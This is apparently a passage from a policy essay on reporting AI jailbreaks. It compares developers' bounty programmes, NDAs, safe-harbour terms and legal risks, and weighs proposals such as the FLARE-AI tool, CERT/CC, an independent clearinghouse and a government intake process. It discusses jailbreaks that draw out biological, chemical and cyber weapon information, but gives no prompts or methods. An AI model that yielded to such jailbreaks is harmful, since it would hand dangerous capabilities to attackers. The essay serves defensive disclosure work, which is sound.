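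| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | For cyberattacks, on Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, after agreeing the timing | None |
| Google | None in its bounty; feedback tools in its products | Users of the product | No jailbreak programme | None |
| Meta | None in its bounty | No jailbreak programme | No jailbreak programme | None |
| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty; an email address for model problems | Anyone | No jailbreak programme | None |

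The researcher's chemical weapon result falls outside all of the paid programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies' 2026 terms mention only biology. A round held the previous year (OpenAI, 2025) had ten questions about biology and chemistry. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five, all on biological safety.

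Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that people outside the bounty programs have no safe way to report a jailbreak for such weapons directly to developers. This is slightly too harsh on Anthropic. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal biological information, and mentions neither an application nor a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's security policy also gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks of any kind.

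But Anthropic promises little to people who use these routes. It says it will acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days, but makes no such promise for jailbreaks sent by email. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic promised on its public form to reply to successful submissions within seven days, but people whose submissions failed might never hear back.

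Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term effort, and instead directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button that gave no receipt and a form for legal complaints with a warning that Google might not act. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

Google's reason is a fair argument against paying for every new wording, since there could be thousands. It is a weaker argument against having an inbox for reports, because someone at Google has to learn about a problem before the company can start repairing it, even if the repair takes a year.

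### Getting into a programme

The paid programmes choose their participants. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of its latest model, with the current classifiers attached.

Developers have good reason to vet participants, who try to extract information about weapons. But choosing them by experience can exclude someone who discovers a serious jailbreak by accident. The forum critique suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment with nothing confidential in it.

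The winning conditions can also be narrow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round covered only the desktop version of Codex. A single prompt had to get answers to all five questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and only the first person to do this would receive the full $25,000. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes.

In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, an improvement on the 2025 round, which had accepted applications for only three weeks. From July 27 the programme covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders can't easily know which newer models it has added.

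Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws in November. An exceptional flaw can now earn over three times as much as a universal biological jailbreak, so a skilled person who needs the money has a reason to look for software flaws instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

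### Agreeing to stay silent

Both biological bounties require an NDA. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI's NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". "Findings" presumably includes even the fact that a model failed the test.

Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. It bans them from disclosing almost anything else, including jailbreaks that have been fixed, the test questions and details of the classifiers. Neither company's published terms give an end date for these restrictions. Anthropic also reserves an indefinite right to share or publish everything participants submit. It could therefore publish its own account of their results, and they would need its consent to dispute that account in public.

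The same companies are more permissive about publishing ordinary software flaws. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish if they coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Google goes further and, under *Expanding Transparency*, will automatically publish security reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication.

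Variants of a jailbreak prompt may still work after a fix. This justifies withholding the prompt for longer, but it doesn't justify never disclosing whether anyone found a jailbreak.

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme is much closer to the software tradition. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. They attribute this openness to pressure from the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic announced the programme when it brought the model back, which supports their explanation. But biological weapons could do more irreversible harm than most cyberattacks, which may explain part of the difference.

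Coordinated publication still leaves the developer some control over the date. In its ordinary security programme, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. If the cyber programme works the same way, Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely.

Some capable people refuse to sign NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Others pointed out that participants who signed had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

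### Waiting for a decision and a fix

If the researcher gets her report to the right person, the developer normally grades it under its own rules, and she has little to compare the decision with. The forum critique complains that nobody outside OpenAI can see which reports its Safety Bug Bounty accepted or rejected, or why. The critique counted only six rewarded flaws, with a recent average payout of $250. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but low participation or strict grading would produce the same numbers.

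Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include statistics on how often a prompt produces the harmful output. A claim that a prompt worked 45 times in 50 attempts is easier to confirm or dispute than a claim that it "usually works", though the success rate doesn't measure how dangerous the outputs were.

None of the jailbreak programmes described here publicly commits the developer to fix a confirmed jailbreak by a set date. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others, but he and Barton-Cooper write that developers still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

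In software security, a researcher can eventually publish a flaw if the vendor doesn't act on the report. The threat of publication often does more than any formal duty to get the flaw fixed. A researcher who has signed an open-ended NDA can no longer make that threat.

### The researcher's legal position

To show that a jailbreak works, a researcher has to ask the model for things its developer prohibits. That breaches the usage policy, so the developer could close her account or perhaps sue her.

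Companies that want reports of software flaws often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, calls safe harbour a cornerstone of vulnerability disclosure. But a safe harbour written for software may not protect someone who tests jailbreaks.

Anthropic's promise not to sue covers research that follows its security policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope. In the same document, Anthropic asks people to email it jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them. Suing someone for doing so would be strange, but the policy doesn't clearly rule it out.

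Some other conditions also fit jailbreaks poorly. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as much as they need to prove it exists. One forbidden answer may be enough to prove a narrow jailbreak, but proving a universal one takes many, and a strict reader could say the researcher had gone too far. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether someone acted in good faith.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by promising safe harbour to researchers whether or not it pays for their findings. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI excluded problems with its models from the bounty but still promised safe harbour to people who researched them in line with its policy.

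A company can waive only its own claims, however. A researcher who tests five developers' models needs a promise from each, and none of these promises binds a prosecutor. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets say their company has long advocated stronger legal protection for independent researchers. HackerOne runs bounty programmes and would benefit from more of them, but academics have argued for the same protection.

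The law is especially strict about sexual images of children, and a researcher may commit a crime just by keeping them as evidence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

Reporting anonymously would reduce the legal risk, but only three of the 12 systems allowed it, including Anthropic's HackerOne programme. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne has since begun to verify researchers' identities before they submit anything. The platform could still withhold a researcher's name from the developer, though researchers worried about legal risk might not want to rely on that.

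### What developers could change themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several reforms that developers could adopt without waiting for a new institution. Under one of them, an NDA would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. The researcher could also inform governments and other affected developers straight away.

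Publishing a general description of the attack would let a researcher warn others and restore some of the pressure on a slow developer, but a skilled reader could rebuild the attack from it. If she can publish only after a fix, the developer can keep her quiet by saying that the fix isn't finished, which will nearly always be partly true of a jailbreak. Letting her publish after a set period avoids this problem.

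They also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to predict the result. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. This would make it harder to quietly downgrade an embarrassing report. But detailed rules for biological weapons could tell an attacker which information matters most, so developers might have to publish general criteria and show the full rules only to vetted experts.

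Another proposal is to keep reporting channels open all year for every serious type of harm. The researcher could then report both her chemical and her cyber findings. But open channels could also attract many poor reports. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate security reports as in 2023, partly because AI agents find flaws and write the reports. Ng reports that HackerOne's volume rose 22% in a single quarter, a rate that would more than double it in a year.

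AI can help sort the reports as well as write them. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, told Ng's publication that AI handles 70% of its submissions without human help. Sorting jailbreak reports would probably be harder to automate, because someone has to judge whether the instructions for a weapon would work, and few people are qualified.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to routinely share jailbreaks and defences with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to do this. Sharing would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. However, each extra recipient makes a leak of the prompt more likely, and developers outside the agreement may learn nothing. The public can't tell how much the members share, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish figures.

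### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to pass jailbreak reports from researchers to developers. A researcher would submit her prompt once, after an identity check. The organisation would grade it under common rules, with outside specialists checking the most dangerous outputs. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

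After the embargo, it would help her publish an account under her own name and pay her from a fund that the developers contribute to. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

Their model is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. A coordinator of this kind would fix more of the process than any other proposal. It would give researchers one place to send reports, take the grading away from the company with the most to lose, and prevent a single vendor from suppressing the result. It couldn't force anyone to fix a jailbreak, but it would embarrass slow developers by publishing repair times.

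An organization that grades AI developers might not be very independent if those developers also funded it. Developers could threaten to leave if they disliked their ratings, and those with the weakest safeguards would have the least reason to join. Funding from governments or charities would reduce this dependence, but those funders would have their own interests.

A more serious danger is that the clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks in one place. A thief who broke into it could find attacks on every developer's models, already tested and sorted by severity, including some that nobody had fixed, whereas a single developer's inbox would mostly contain attacks on that company's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would make the collection larger.

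Collections of jailbreak prompts already exist. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for jailbreaks, reported during the Fable 5 shutdown that it already had 11 that worked on the model. It says it tests every model against every jailbreak that has ever worked. Keeping old prompts lets an organisation check whether a fix has lasted or whether a new model has the same weakness.

A clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting each prompt after grading it and passing it on, keeping only a general description, the rating and the dates. It would then need the developers' help with later tests, which would make it somewhat less independent. It could instead keep prompts on machines with no internet connection. Neither method protects prompts during the embargo, when they are most dangerous and several organisations have copies.

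### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of this reporting system already exists in an early form. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. A researcher first answers a few questions that classify the problem, then sees only the questions relevant to it. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30 fields.

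The tool collects details that many forms omit. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem, they need to know the model's version and mode as well as its name, and whether the person used the company's own website or another product, such as the code editor Cursor. If a report involves sexual images of children, the tool directs the person to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

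FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The researcher can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security organisations and incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue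 of known vulnerabilities.

FLARE-AI mainly spares people who report jailbreaks from searching for the right channels and entering the same information repeatedly. It doesn't release anyone from an NDA or oblige a developer to respond. At its launch in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is uncertain how many jailbreaks CERT/CC would take on, because its procedures developed around software flaws that vendors can patch.

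Easier distribution could also lead researchers to publish attack prompts by mistake. The tool preselects suitable recipients, which can include databases that publish reports. A researcher who pasted her full prompt into the description and didn't check the list could make it public. A separate field for the prompt, sent only to developers and coordinators, would make this less likely.

### A government intake process

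CNAS proposes that the US government take the central role. It wants the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from other companies, assess the risk and inform the rest of the government.

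The response would depend on the assessed risk. For a modest problem, the developer might only need to block the jailbreak. More serious cases could lead to broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model. If a jailbreak gave many people new hacking abilities, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

This proposal would give officials an agreed way to assess jailbreaks, which they lacked in the Fable 5 dispute. It is also the only one of these proposals backed by an institution, the Commerce Department, that can compel a developer to act.

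Officials with this power might overreact, or treat a company according to its political standing. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it could want to use a jailbreak that it was supposed to help fix. Researchers outside the United States may not want to share jailbreaks with it. A government store of working prompts would attract thieves as much as a private clearinghouse would, though it might be better guarded.

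CNAS would also have the agencies "authorize public disclosure" in a way that minimises security risks. If researchers therefore needed permission to publish, an official veto would replace the developer's, and people who had never signed an NDA would lose their current freedom to publish without permission. The government could avoid this by limiting how long it can ask a researcher to wait. If officials gave no specific reason for a longer delay before that limit ended, the researcher could publish a general account and keep the prompt private.
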